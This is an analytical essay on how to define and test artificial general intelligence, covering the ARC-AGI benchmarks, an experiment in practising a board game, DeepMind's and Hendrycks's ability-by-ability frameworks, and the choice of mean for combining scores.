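Both sides of the best-known dispute over whether AGI has arrived reject economic definitions. The *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) answers yes. Johnson, in an article for the University of California, quotes Chen as saying that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

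Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as strong performance across a broad range of domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. They don't require perfection, mastery of everything, a body or a humanlike way of thinking, because no individual human is perfect and minds may differ. They propose tiers of evidence rather than a single decisive test. The lowest tier is adequate conversation. The next, where they place leading models, includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. They don't require the highest tier, revolutionary scientific discovery, because few humans reach it.

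This answers the questions about tasks and level better than the composite claim does, but it is weaker on what would count against it. Chen and colleagues respond to complaints about models' false statements by pointing out that people have false memories and biases too. That is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfection, but a test would need a limit on how many errors, and of what kinds, are acceptable.

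In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus deny that AGI has arrived, but they too leave parts of the test for it unspecified. They require robust competence across a wide range of environments, but don't list the tasks or set a level of performance. They cite Legg and Hutter's 2007 account of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments, which makes intelligence a matter of degree but sets no threshold. They count reliance on human help against current systems without saying how much help is acceptable, though human employees also get instructions and have their work checked. They clearly require success to extend to new situations, but don't name a result that would change their minds.

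In a summary of the case quoted in the blog post *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), Capraro argues that people who announce AGI have shifted the meaning of the term from robustness and reliability to success on benchmarks. This is a claim about the definition of AGI, so even if it is correct, it isn't evidence of what current systems can do. Requiring AGI to have lasting goals of its own is also a choice of definition.

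Capraro also objects that benchmark performance is different from the ability to handle novelty. Whether models fail on new problems is an empirical question, and some of the evidence in the reply is out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discount proofs of some of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems as recombinations of known techniques, partly because some of those problems were merely obscure, but AI systems have since solved far more famous ones. The reply also cites workplace studies from 2023 and a forecast of small productivity gains, which is inconsistent with its rejection of economic definitions. Its better evidence is a medical study in which small changes to the inputs made models' answers unstable. Researchers can repeat that kind of experiment on each new system.

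The remaining point in Capraro's summary is that very different processes can produce the same output. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a study in which language models and people often gave news sources the same reliability ratings. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back, while the models still gave confident answers. So the difference in process did show up in behaviour once researchers looked at those cases. A difference that never affected behaviour on any task would be relevant only if the definition of general intelligence made it so.

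Some critics want the definition to cover more than what a system does. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the conclusion of Chen and colleagues' *Nature* comment to functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on what a system does. A reader who rejects functionalism can accept every test score the comment cites and still deny its conclusion. Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* argues that we must settle what intelligence is before we can say whether a machine has it. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) argues that the question itself is flawed, because human-level intelligence consists of many abilities and the answer is yes for some and no for others.

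How well people would do on a strict test is also unclear. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell reserve "emergent intelligence" for doing more with less, by applying general ideas across very different fields. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues in reply that this standard would exclude almost all intelligent human action, because human expertise is mostly brittle and tied to one field. On that view, a system made of millions of specialised modules could count as generally intelligent. Testers can check this claim about human expertise by giving experts problems from outside their fields. If the experts also do badly, a machine's failure on the same problems is poor evidence that it lacks the general intelligence people have.

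## Tests of learning on unfamiliar tasks

Giving experts problems from outside their fields would show how well people handle tasks they haven't prepared for. Some researchers want to define machine intelligence by the same ability, and two of their definitions are formulas.

### Legg and Hutter's sum over all environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To avoid picking the environments themselves, they include every one that a computer program could produce. The intelligence of an agent π is then

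Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ.

An environment here is a program that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, much as a video game does. V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. The weights keep the infinite sum finite. They also reflect Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, because agents that expect simple patterns do best in the environments with the most weight.

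The formula has the advantage of needing no list of tasks, but its weights are hard to defend. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the formula. Simulating a working hospital would take an enormous program, so success there adds almost nothing to an agent's total, while predicting a simple repeating sequence adds far more.

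Nobody can calculate the sum exactly, because it has infinitely many terms and each requires K(μ), which no program can find in every case. Proving that a program is the shortest for its environment requires knowing what every shorter program does, but some of those run forever, and there is no general method for identifying which. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, avoid this problem by generating environments as random programs. Shorter programs come up more often, so an agent's average reward estimates its score without anyone calculating K.

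The value also depends on the reference machine, effectively the programming language used to measure K. Suppose agent A earns 0.9 in a maze and 0.1 in a card game, and agent B does the reverse. In a language where the maze takes 3 bits and the card game 6, the games add 0.9/8 + 0.1/64 ≈ 0.114 to A's score and only 0.027 to B's. If the lengths are swapped, B leads by the same margin. An environment's shortest programs in any two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the languages. But a 100-bit translator still allows an environment's weight to change by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. The tester must therefore choose a language instead of choosing tasks, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one language over another.

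### Chollet's case for measuring efficiency

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that adding up rewards is the wrong way to measure intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) starts from the premise that developers can produce skill at any task they know about, by building in knowledge or supplying training data. A chess program can beat every human and still be unable to play draughts. The premise is well supported. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave old and new language models the same practice, most of the new models' lead disappeared.

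Equal skill can therefore hide unequal ability to learn. Someone who passes a driving test after 20 lessons may drive no better than someone who needed 200, but they learned much faster. Chollet identifies intelligence with the learning process and treats skill as its product. This is a choice of definition, and a company that only wants its invoices processed may reasonably not care how the system learned to do it. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole notion reduces to it.

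If intelligence is the ability to learn, a measure has to take account of what the learner started with and how much practice it got. Chollet's full formula is long, but it has roughly this form:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience).

Generalisation difficulty is how far the test situations differ from anything the system practised on. Chollet defines it in terms of program lengths, as he does the two quantities in the denominator, so his measure can't be calculated exactly either.

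The denominator of Chollet's formula, which covers prior knowledge and practice, is the hardest part to apply. A language model has read more text than a person could in thousands of lifetimes, while a person has an evolved brain and years of handling objects, and nobody knows how to put these on one scale. Chollet's practical answer was to write new puzzles that need only knowledge people acquire in early childhood, such as that objects persist and can be counted. This limits the knowledge the puzzles require but doesn't measure how much knowledge and practice a system brought to them, so the scores cover only the numerator.

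### The ARC puzzles

The puzzles make up the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI. Here is a small one in the same style, with digits for colours and 0 for an empty square:

| Example 1, before | Example 1, after | Example 2, before | Example 2, after | New grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 3 0 0 | 0 7 0 0 | 2 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 6 0 |
| 0 3 3 0 | 0 7 7 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
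| 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 4 4 | 0 0 2 2 | 8 8 0 0 |
| 0 0 0 7 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 4 0 | 0 0 2 0 | 8 8 0 0 |

In both examples, the larger shape takes the colour of the lone square, and the lone square disappears. In the first, the 3s turn into 7s and the single 7 disappears. Applied to the new grid, this rule leaves a block of four 6s at the bottom left and nothing else. Two other rules fit some of the evidence but fail. If the higher number always replaced the lower one, the 4s in the second example would not turn into 2s. A rule that the shape takes the colour in the corner fits both examples, but the only coloured corner in the new grid belongs to the shape itself, so the rule gives it no new colour. A solver gets credit only if every square is right.

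ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept this format. According to Aguilera Briones, its designers made it harder for systems that had used more computation to beat the first version. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a 64×64 grid and has to find out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones. *Schema* (2026), which introduces an agent for such games, reports 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones on which the organisers run models, and 55 private ones for a competition.

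People find all three versions manageable, but their scores are far from perfect. The average person solves roughly 60% of the puzzles in both ARC-AGI-1's public test set and ARC-AGI-2. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, tried ARC-AGI-3's games on about 500 members of the public. It says that humans can solve all of the games, though a typical person may not solve every one.

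*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the games, explains that they are scored on efficiency as well as success. It measures efficiency by counting the actions a player takes in a game it has never seen. If people need h actions to complete a level and the system needs a larger number a, the system gets (h/a)² of the credit. On a level that takes people 20 actions, a system that takes 40 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 4%. The human figure is the median among players who finished the level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. The time a system spends thinking between moves does not affect its score.

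### From under 1% to 100%

Progress on the first version was slow for five years. ARC Prize (2024) reports that the best score in its public competition rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024. OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% that December, and ARC Prize's *Results* page lists the leading models of November 2026 all at 98.5%. On ARC-AGI-2, the page lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. Competition entries, which must run offline on limited hardware, improved just as quickly. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% a year later.

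ARC-AGI-3 remained difficult for leading AI models for about six months. Buntz (2026), reporting on GPT-6 Astra for *Research & Development World*, writes that every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched. The table shows later results from ARC Prize and Faisal's report.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard scaffold | Highest score listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 7.8% |
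| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The two columns differ mainly in what a model can retain from earlier moves. With ARC Prize's standard scaffold, it keeps only the notes it writes. A "provider adapter" instead uses the developer's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. Fable 5.2 ranks first with the standard scaffold, but GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first with the adapter.

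The dispute over which scaffold is fair began in July, when OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol could beat Opus 5 if it ran with OpenAI's latest interface and two extra settings. According to The Decoder, Chollet thinks testers may use general settings available to every customer if they report the settings and the cost, but may not use a scaffold built for the benchmark. That seems right. The human players could remember their reasoning between moves, so the adapter comes closer to their conditions. The standard scaffold is still useful for comparing models, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with it.

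### Learning, computation or practice

Better memory explains only part of the rise. A forum commenter, intenex, quotes ARC Prize's estimate that Sol would have scored about 30% with OpenAI's interface. By that estimate, the gain from Sol to GPT-6 Astra was about 70 points with the developer's memory features and 55 without them.

Extra computation made a large difference on the first version. o3 scored 87.5% using 172 times as much computation as a run that scored 75.7%, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC systems, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in cost more than a thousandfold. Computation mattered much less for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at six effort settings, and with the adapter the scores ranged from 96.7% at "none" to 99.9% at "high". Fortune (2026) reports suspicions that AI companies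 raise their scores by re-running tests under different conditions. OpenAI could have gained about 3 points through its choice of effort setting, compared with 37 through its choice of scaffold.

The model still cost far more than human players, but the score doesn't reflect this because ARC Prize counts actions, not money. The model's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

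Training on similar puzzles is harder to rule out. ARC Prize (2025) found signs of it in its own earlier tests, where a model's reasoning used the colours that ARC assigns to digits, though nobody had told the model about colours. Beger and colleagues' finding that GPT-5.2 did worse when symbols replaced the familiar digits also suggests such training. A reader commenting on The Algorithmic Bridge argues that developers beat every such benchmark by making large collections of similar games, which defeats the purpose of a test of novelty. ARC Prize (2026) replies, in effect, that nobody can memorise hidden games.

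Astra could not have known the rules of a hidden game, so it must have worked them out while playing, which is learning in the ordinary sense. It used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes on objects, rules and plans in a compact code that it invented as it played. But practice on thousands of similar games could also have taught Astra how to work out rules of this kind, just as years of video games help a human player. Researchers would need to test the same model before and after such practice to measure that effect, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed what Astra trained on.

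Learning is easier to observe in an open system. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry built on a Qwen model that anyone can download. The system tests guesses about a game's rules with short bursts of actions, then writes the confirmed rules and rejected guesses to files that it consults later. The model's weights don't change during a game. The system scored 75.6% on ARC-AGI-3 with one graphics processor and nine hours of running time. Frieder attributes the result to a combination of many design choices, including some extra training on recordings of the system's own attempts.

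Some of the early failures may have had little to do with learning. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception rather than planning determines how well systems do on ARC-AGI-3. A model that receives each screen as thousands of numbers may fail to see a shape that is obvious to a person. If so, part of the rise in scores from under 1% came from models reading the grids better.

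Chollet himself has interpreted the results cautiously throughout. He said in January 2025 that passing ARC-AGI-1 shows a system has some ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, but reveals little about how much. Later that year, in the talk abstract *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025), he wrote that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". The gains of 2026 don't refute that claim as written, because they may come from training done after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. As a forecast of what AI systems would soon be able to do, though, the claim would have been badly wrong.

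ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in action efficiency, but they lost it within six months. It also notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Aguilera Briones had similarly criticised the whole approach, arguing that a test built on one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for that class.

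The scores are also a poor measure of efficiency as Chollet defined it. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes a small model that learned only from ARC's own puzzles, at a cost of 67 cents. It also scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions another small model, trained from scratch, that reached 36% on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-6.2 scores more than twice as high, but it has had vastly more training data. If that data counts as experience in Chollet's formula, the small model might rank as more intelligent. Few people would accept that ranking, which suggests either that most of a large model's training data shouldn't count, or that efficiency is only part of what people mean by intelligence.

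### Practice at a long board game

An ARC-AGI-3 game ends once the player has worked it out, but many jobs take much longer to learn. To test whether a system gets better with practice, Epoch AI built EBR-bench around Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. The benchmark uses a segment of the game that has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours. A model plays the segment ten times and can keep notes between games. Only the better of its last two games counts, so it can experiment in the first eight.

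The first results, in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), showed almost no learning. Over as many as 30 games, the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat and far below an expert's score of 20 objectives. The models' handling of "fatigue" and their choice of decks of cards may explain these results. Fatigue makes players lose cards, and a day in the game ends when the cards run out. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1 fatigue per round, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. The models also kept choosing similar decks, although the choice of deck can double the best possible score. A guide written by an experienced player raised their scores by only two to three and a half objectives.

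These findings date from July and no longer hold for the best models. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 in one setting achieved five more objectives when it had ten games than when it had two, and other leading models gained two or three. A model that was simply better at the game from the start would do well in both conditions, so the difference isolates what it learned from the extra games. Outside auditors had complained that the set-up gave models too little help with their notes, so the gains may understate what the models can learn.

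GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, Epoch AI reports. Epoch AI then banned the card because it let players skip the planning that EBR-bench was meant to test. The best human player had also used the card, and earlier models had held it without discovering what it could do. Finding such a trick is a clear case of learning from experience, so although the ban makes the benchmark a better test of playing Earthborne Rangers well, it arguably makes it a worse test of learning.

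Since Astra's release, leading models have on average outscored the median human and have occasionally matched the best human. But Epoch AI recruited only 15 people, through contacts of its benchmark's creators, and two dropped out. Because a person can play each game for the first time only once, it also had to estimate human learning differently from model learning, by comparing each person's first two games with their last two.

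### Training a model on the world of 1911

The designers of all these tests already know how to find the answers. ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation plans to release in early 2027, is meant to require new ideas. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a more ambitious test of whether a system can produce new ideas. Developers would train it only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could develop general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," Hassabis says in The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

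The design is appealing because it controls experience by date, but it would need several other controls to work. Later knowledge can enter the training data through reprints with modern introductions, wrongly dated scans, or example conversations that developers write to teach a model to answer questions. Testers could look for leaks by asking about events after 1911, but a model that fails to mention the First World War may still have learned from a modern physics footnote. The prompt can also give away part of the answer. Asking whether gravity might be a curvature of space reveals the central idea, and even asking for a new theory of gravity narrows the search.

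The testers would also have to decide in advance what counts as success. A strict test would require equations that give the known drift in Mercury's orbit without adjustment, and the correct bending of starlight by the Sun. The system should have to commit to one theory. If it produced 10,000 and a modern physicist picked the right one, the physicist would have supplied much of the insight. The exact cut-off date also matters, because Einstein had already predicted the bending of starlight in a 1911 paper, at about half the true amount.

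A failure would be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, so a model might fail because it never learned the physics of its own time. Testers would need to check that it could solve the textbook problems of 1911 and derive some less remarkable results from the following years. Small models trained only on text from before a cutoff date do exist. One, Ranke-4B, has 4 billion parameters and has a version trained from scratch on text up to 1913. But its makers built it for historical research, and it is far smaller than the models that do well on current physics problems.

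Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicts in *LLMs can't jump* that language models would fail Hassabis's test for a deeper reason. Zahavy argues that they can find patterns in data and are rapidly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for inventing a new explanation when there is little data to suggest it, as Einstein did. AI systems have since proved famous conjectures in mathematics, but those proofs don't settle whether AI can invent explanations, because a conjecture already states the question. If a system passed Hassabis's test, that could be strong evidence against Zahavy's argument. A single discovery might be partly luck, though, so testers would want to repeat the test with other breakthroughs, such as evolution or quantum mechanics.

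Even in a well-controlled test, failure would not show that a system lacks the general intelligence people have. Nearly all of the thousands of physicists who had access to the knowledge of 1911 would have failed too.

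## Comparisons with people, ability by ability

Some researchers break human cognition into a list of abilities that nearly every adult has, such as remembering yesterday's conversation, following a film and hearing whether two words rhyme, and compare an AI system with people on each one. They choose these abilities over feats such as working out general relativity, which hardly anyone could have done. Comparing ability by ability gives a claim of general intelligence a stated range of abilities and a stated level of performance, which the typical claim that Aguilera Briones examined lacked.

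The most widely used list of human abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. The theory draws on about a century of studies in which psychologists gave people many tests and applied factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Scores for vocabulary and general knowledge, for example, correlate more closely with each other than with speed at matching symbols. The theory has three levels: dozens of narrow abilities, such as recalling a short list; broad abilities, such as reasoning and processing speed; and a single general factor at the top. Most major IQ tests now follow this scheme, at least loosely.

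### Ten abilities worth ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It derives ten abilities from CHC theory and scores each out of 10, so a total of 100 means AGI. The table shows a sample task for each ability and the points that OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) earned.

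| Ability | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that fits fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
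| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a story read yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat shape that folds into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Find the largest of several numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

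Hendrycks and colleagues base these scores on descriptions of what a system must be able to do, with examples, and let graders use the best tests available at the time rather than a fixed set of items. They usually treat a good score on an existing dataset as necessary but not sufficient. Graders can switch to new items, which protects the measure from contamination and saturation. But two graders may score the same system differently, and the totals have no error bars.

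Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from handling images and sound, which GPT-4 couldn't do. Neither model scored any points for storing new long-term memories. A model's weights stay fixed after training, so nothing carries over from one conversation to the next unless something outside the model supplies it. Developers work around this by giving the model long histories or letting it search documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strength to cover for a missing ability. They argue that long inputs take a lot of computation and stop working when a task depends on days or weeks of accumulated context.

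A workaround may deserve more than a zero. A system that saves a shopping list to a file and reads it back the next day has done what the sample questions require, and people write lists too. If the workaround fails over several weeks, a test that lasts several weeks will show it, and graders won't have to decide whether notes count as memory.

In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, expects GPT-5.4 with an agent scaffold to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but gives no score. Some of GPT-5's gaps have almost certainly narrowed. GPT-5 lost three points for reasoning, all on inferring rules from examples or feedback, which the best models of November 2026 do very well in ARC's puzzles and games. Progress on long-term memory is harder to guess. Khoja and Hiscott (2025),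 in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, judge it the only gap that needs a breakthrough rather than ordinary engineering. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring more than 95 points by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

### Google DeepMind's protocol

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026, criticises earlier efforts, including this one, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). Two more, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. The evaluation has three stages.

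1. Testers run the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, vary in format and difficulty, and pass an independent audit.
2. A large sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, testers work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms. The ten percentages form its cognitive profile.

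This human baseline is much better defined than "a well-educated adult". In the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, a person must have mastered everything on the list to score 100 points. Few people may qualify, and DeepMind's protocol would measure how many do.

The DeepMind researchers illustrate the method with hypothetical systems. One that falls below the human median in any faculty has "significant cognitive weaknesses", while one above the median in all ten would probably do well in many real situations. Only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten if the faculties were unrelated, or one in 11 if scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5. Under either assumption, most people would have a significant weakness too, so finding one in a machine doesn't by itself set the machine apart from people.

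Reporting the percentage of people a system outperforms can also magnify small differences. If 95% of the sample gets every item of an easy task right, a system that makes one mistake does worse than 95% of people. The protocol calls for tasks of varied difficulty, which should limit this effect.

DeepMind found that existing tests had the largest gaps in learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. To fill them, it launched a Kaggle competition with $200,000 in prizes alongside *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. One prize for executive functions went to Turn Bench, a set of simple games that its co-designer describes in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In one type of game, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that will produce them, and the goal changes partway through. Anthropic's small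 model Claude Haiku once wrote that committing to the farm had been "a critical mistake", then kept building even though it could no longer finish in time. Other games involve battles between creatures whose strengths the player has to discover. The model Qwen3-30B found a winning match-up on its third turn, then wasted turns re-checking worse ones.

Five people tried the battle games and found them trivial. That suggests the games are easy for humans, but five people are far from the representative sample that stage two requires. The co-designer also concedes that nobody knows whether Turn Bench scores predict performance at real work, and that a different prompt might lead to better play. The competition produced promising tasks, but they still need private versions and proper human baselines before anyone can use them in a profile.

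In November 2026, Google DeepMind added a benchmark of 544 simple prompts that measures whether models answer everyday questions correctly every time rather than just once (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). A profile might not show that a model answers inconsistently if testers ran each task only once.

### How to combine the scores

People usually want a single verdict from a profile's ten scores. Suppose a system scores 90% on nine abilities and zero on the tenth. The arithmetic mean, which adds the scores and divides by ten, is 81%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root, is zero. If the threshold for AGI were 80%, the system would pass using the arithmetic mean and fail using the geometric mean.

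Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the arithmetic mean because it lets strengths make up for the total absence of an essential ability. Both means belong to one family. For scores s₁ to s₁₀ and an exponent p,

mean = ( (s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10 )^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean. The lower p is, the more the weakest scores count.

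| Scores | Arithmetic (p = 1) | Geometric (p = 0) | Harmonic (p = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 90%, one at 0% | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| Nine at 90%, one at 1% | 81% | 57% | 9% |
| Nine at 90%, one at 10% | 82% | 72% | 50% |
| All ten at 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Fourati's proposed score averages the means over all exponents from −1 to 1, so a system does well only if its abilities are both high and even. GPT-5 falls from 58% to 24% on this measure, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. The 58% is Fourati's starting figure, which is one point above the published total.

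The table also shows a weakness of the stricter means. Raising the worst ability from 0% to 1% lifts the geometric mean by 57 points, yet few tests can distinguish those two levels. Fourati's calculation replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, so GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% despite its zero for memory storage. The replacement appears to be a millionth of full marks. A billionth would have given about 8%, and a hundredth about 39%.

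Fourati cites as support that GPT-5's 24% is close to the 10% to 18% that versions of it scored on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support, because the 24% is an average over ten abilities while the ARC-AGI-2 scores are shares of puzzles solved, and there is no reason to expect them to be equal.

The right rule depends on what the system is for. If a job needs every ability and nobody else can supply a missing one, a system with a single zero will fail, so a strict mean is appropriate. If a person or another program can take over the weak part, the system's strengths do compensate. For a given kind of work, researchers could give many systems the same projects and see which mean best predicts success.

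The overall score also depends on how the abilities are divided. Hendrycks and colleagues divide memory into three abilities, so it carries 30 of the 100 points. Counting it as one ability, as DeepMind does, would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 65%.

Under any of these means, a system scores 100% only if it has full marks on every ability, so the choice of mean doesn't affect whether a system meets Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. It does affect claims about how close a system is, and whether it passes any lower threshold. A system could reach Khoja's 95 points, for instance, with full marks on nine abilities and half marks on memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, and recommend publishing the profile with it.

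### Whether a task measures the same thing in a machine

Every comparison so far assumes that a task which measures an ability in people measures the same ability in a machine. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance. A test has it if two takers with equal ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to:

P(score | ability, person) = P(score | ability, machine).

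Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known reasoning test, shows how such a comparison can fail. Each problem is a grid of shapes with one missing, and the test-taker has to work out which shape completes the pattern. Khoja and Hiscott report that the top models of 2025 did worse than most people when given the problems as images. When given the same problems as text, the models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. For a person with normal sight, the hard part is the reasoning, but much of the models' difficulty lay in seeing the shapes. A person and a model that reasoned equally well would therefore have got different scores on the image version.

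The text version may also have been easier because whoever describes the shapes has already picked out the features that matter. A second example avoids this problem. An engineer enlarged some ARC puzzles without changing their logic, and the models' accuracy dropped sharply, though people would hardly notice the change. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the models' weakness was in perception rather than reasoning. This is plausible, but it also means that the original scores were a poor measure of reasoning.

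High scores can mislead in the same way. GPT-4 got full marks for working memory with text and none for reasoning. Fourati notes that the two are linked in people, because limits on working memory hold back reasoning. A person has to keep a list of digits in mind, but a model can consult the list in its input at any time. Recalling the list is therefore much weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than of a person's.

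Psychologists check for invariance by matching people from two groups on their overall scores and looking for items that are still much harder for one group. DeepMind's second stage would produce the data for this kind of check, since people and machines do the same tasks, but none of the three stages includes it. An item that fails the check can still show whether a system can do that task, but it can't support a conclusion about the ability it is meant to measure.

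### People as the yardstick

Humans are the only agreed example of general intelligence, and psychologists have spent a century developing tests for them. Comparing AI systems with people is also useful in practice, because most jobs, tools and institutions were designed around what people can do. A system that lacks an ordinary human ability will probably run into trouble somewhere. Users noticed that AI systems lacked long-term memory, for example, long before anyone scored it. Testing a claim that a system matches people, such as Legg's "minimal AGI", requires a comparison with people.

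But CHC theory comes from studying how people differ, so it can overlook what they all share. A study of why some runners are faster than others would not list having two legs, even though running requires them. Abilities that almost every adult has to the same degree barely show up in factor analysis, and a machine may lack those abilities. DeepMind's broader list, which also draws on experiments and studies of patients, reduces this risk.

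The psychologist Alison Gopnik says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She points out that abilities can conflict, as in young children, who learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly. A profile can still be used despite this objection, because it reports each ability separately and doesn't assume a general one. The objection is more serious for the total score. If machines face similar trade-offs, a developer who raises the weakest scores to match people may lose more valuable strengths.

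Comparisons with people also don't measure abilities that people lack. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* accepts that AI systems probably have cognitive processes that humans don't, and that some human ones may not matter for machines. Even for abilities that people do have, the scale used by Hendrycks and colleagues stops at the human level. GPT-5 gets all ten points for mathematics, and a system that proved conjectures no mathematician could prove would get the same ten. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore define some dangerous kinds of AI separately, including systems that can engineer a pandemic virus or carry out complex cyberattacks on infrastructure, and note that these could arrive before AGI does.

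## Whether scores reflect one general ability, and in what units

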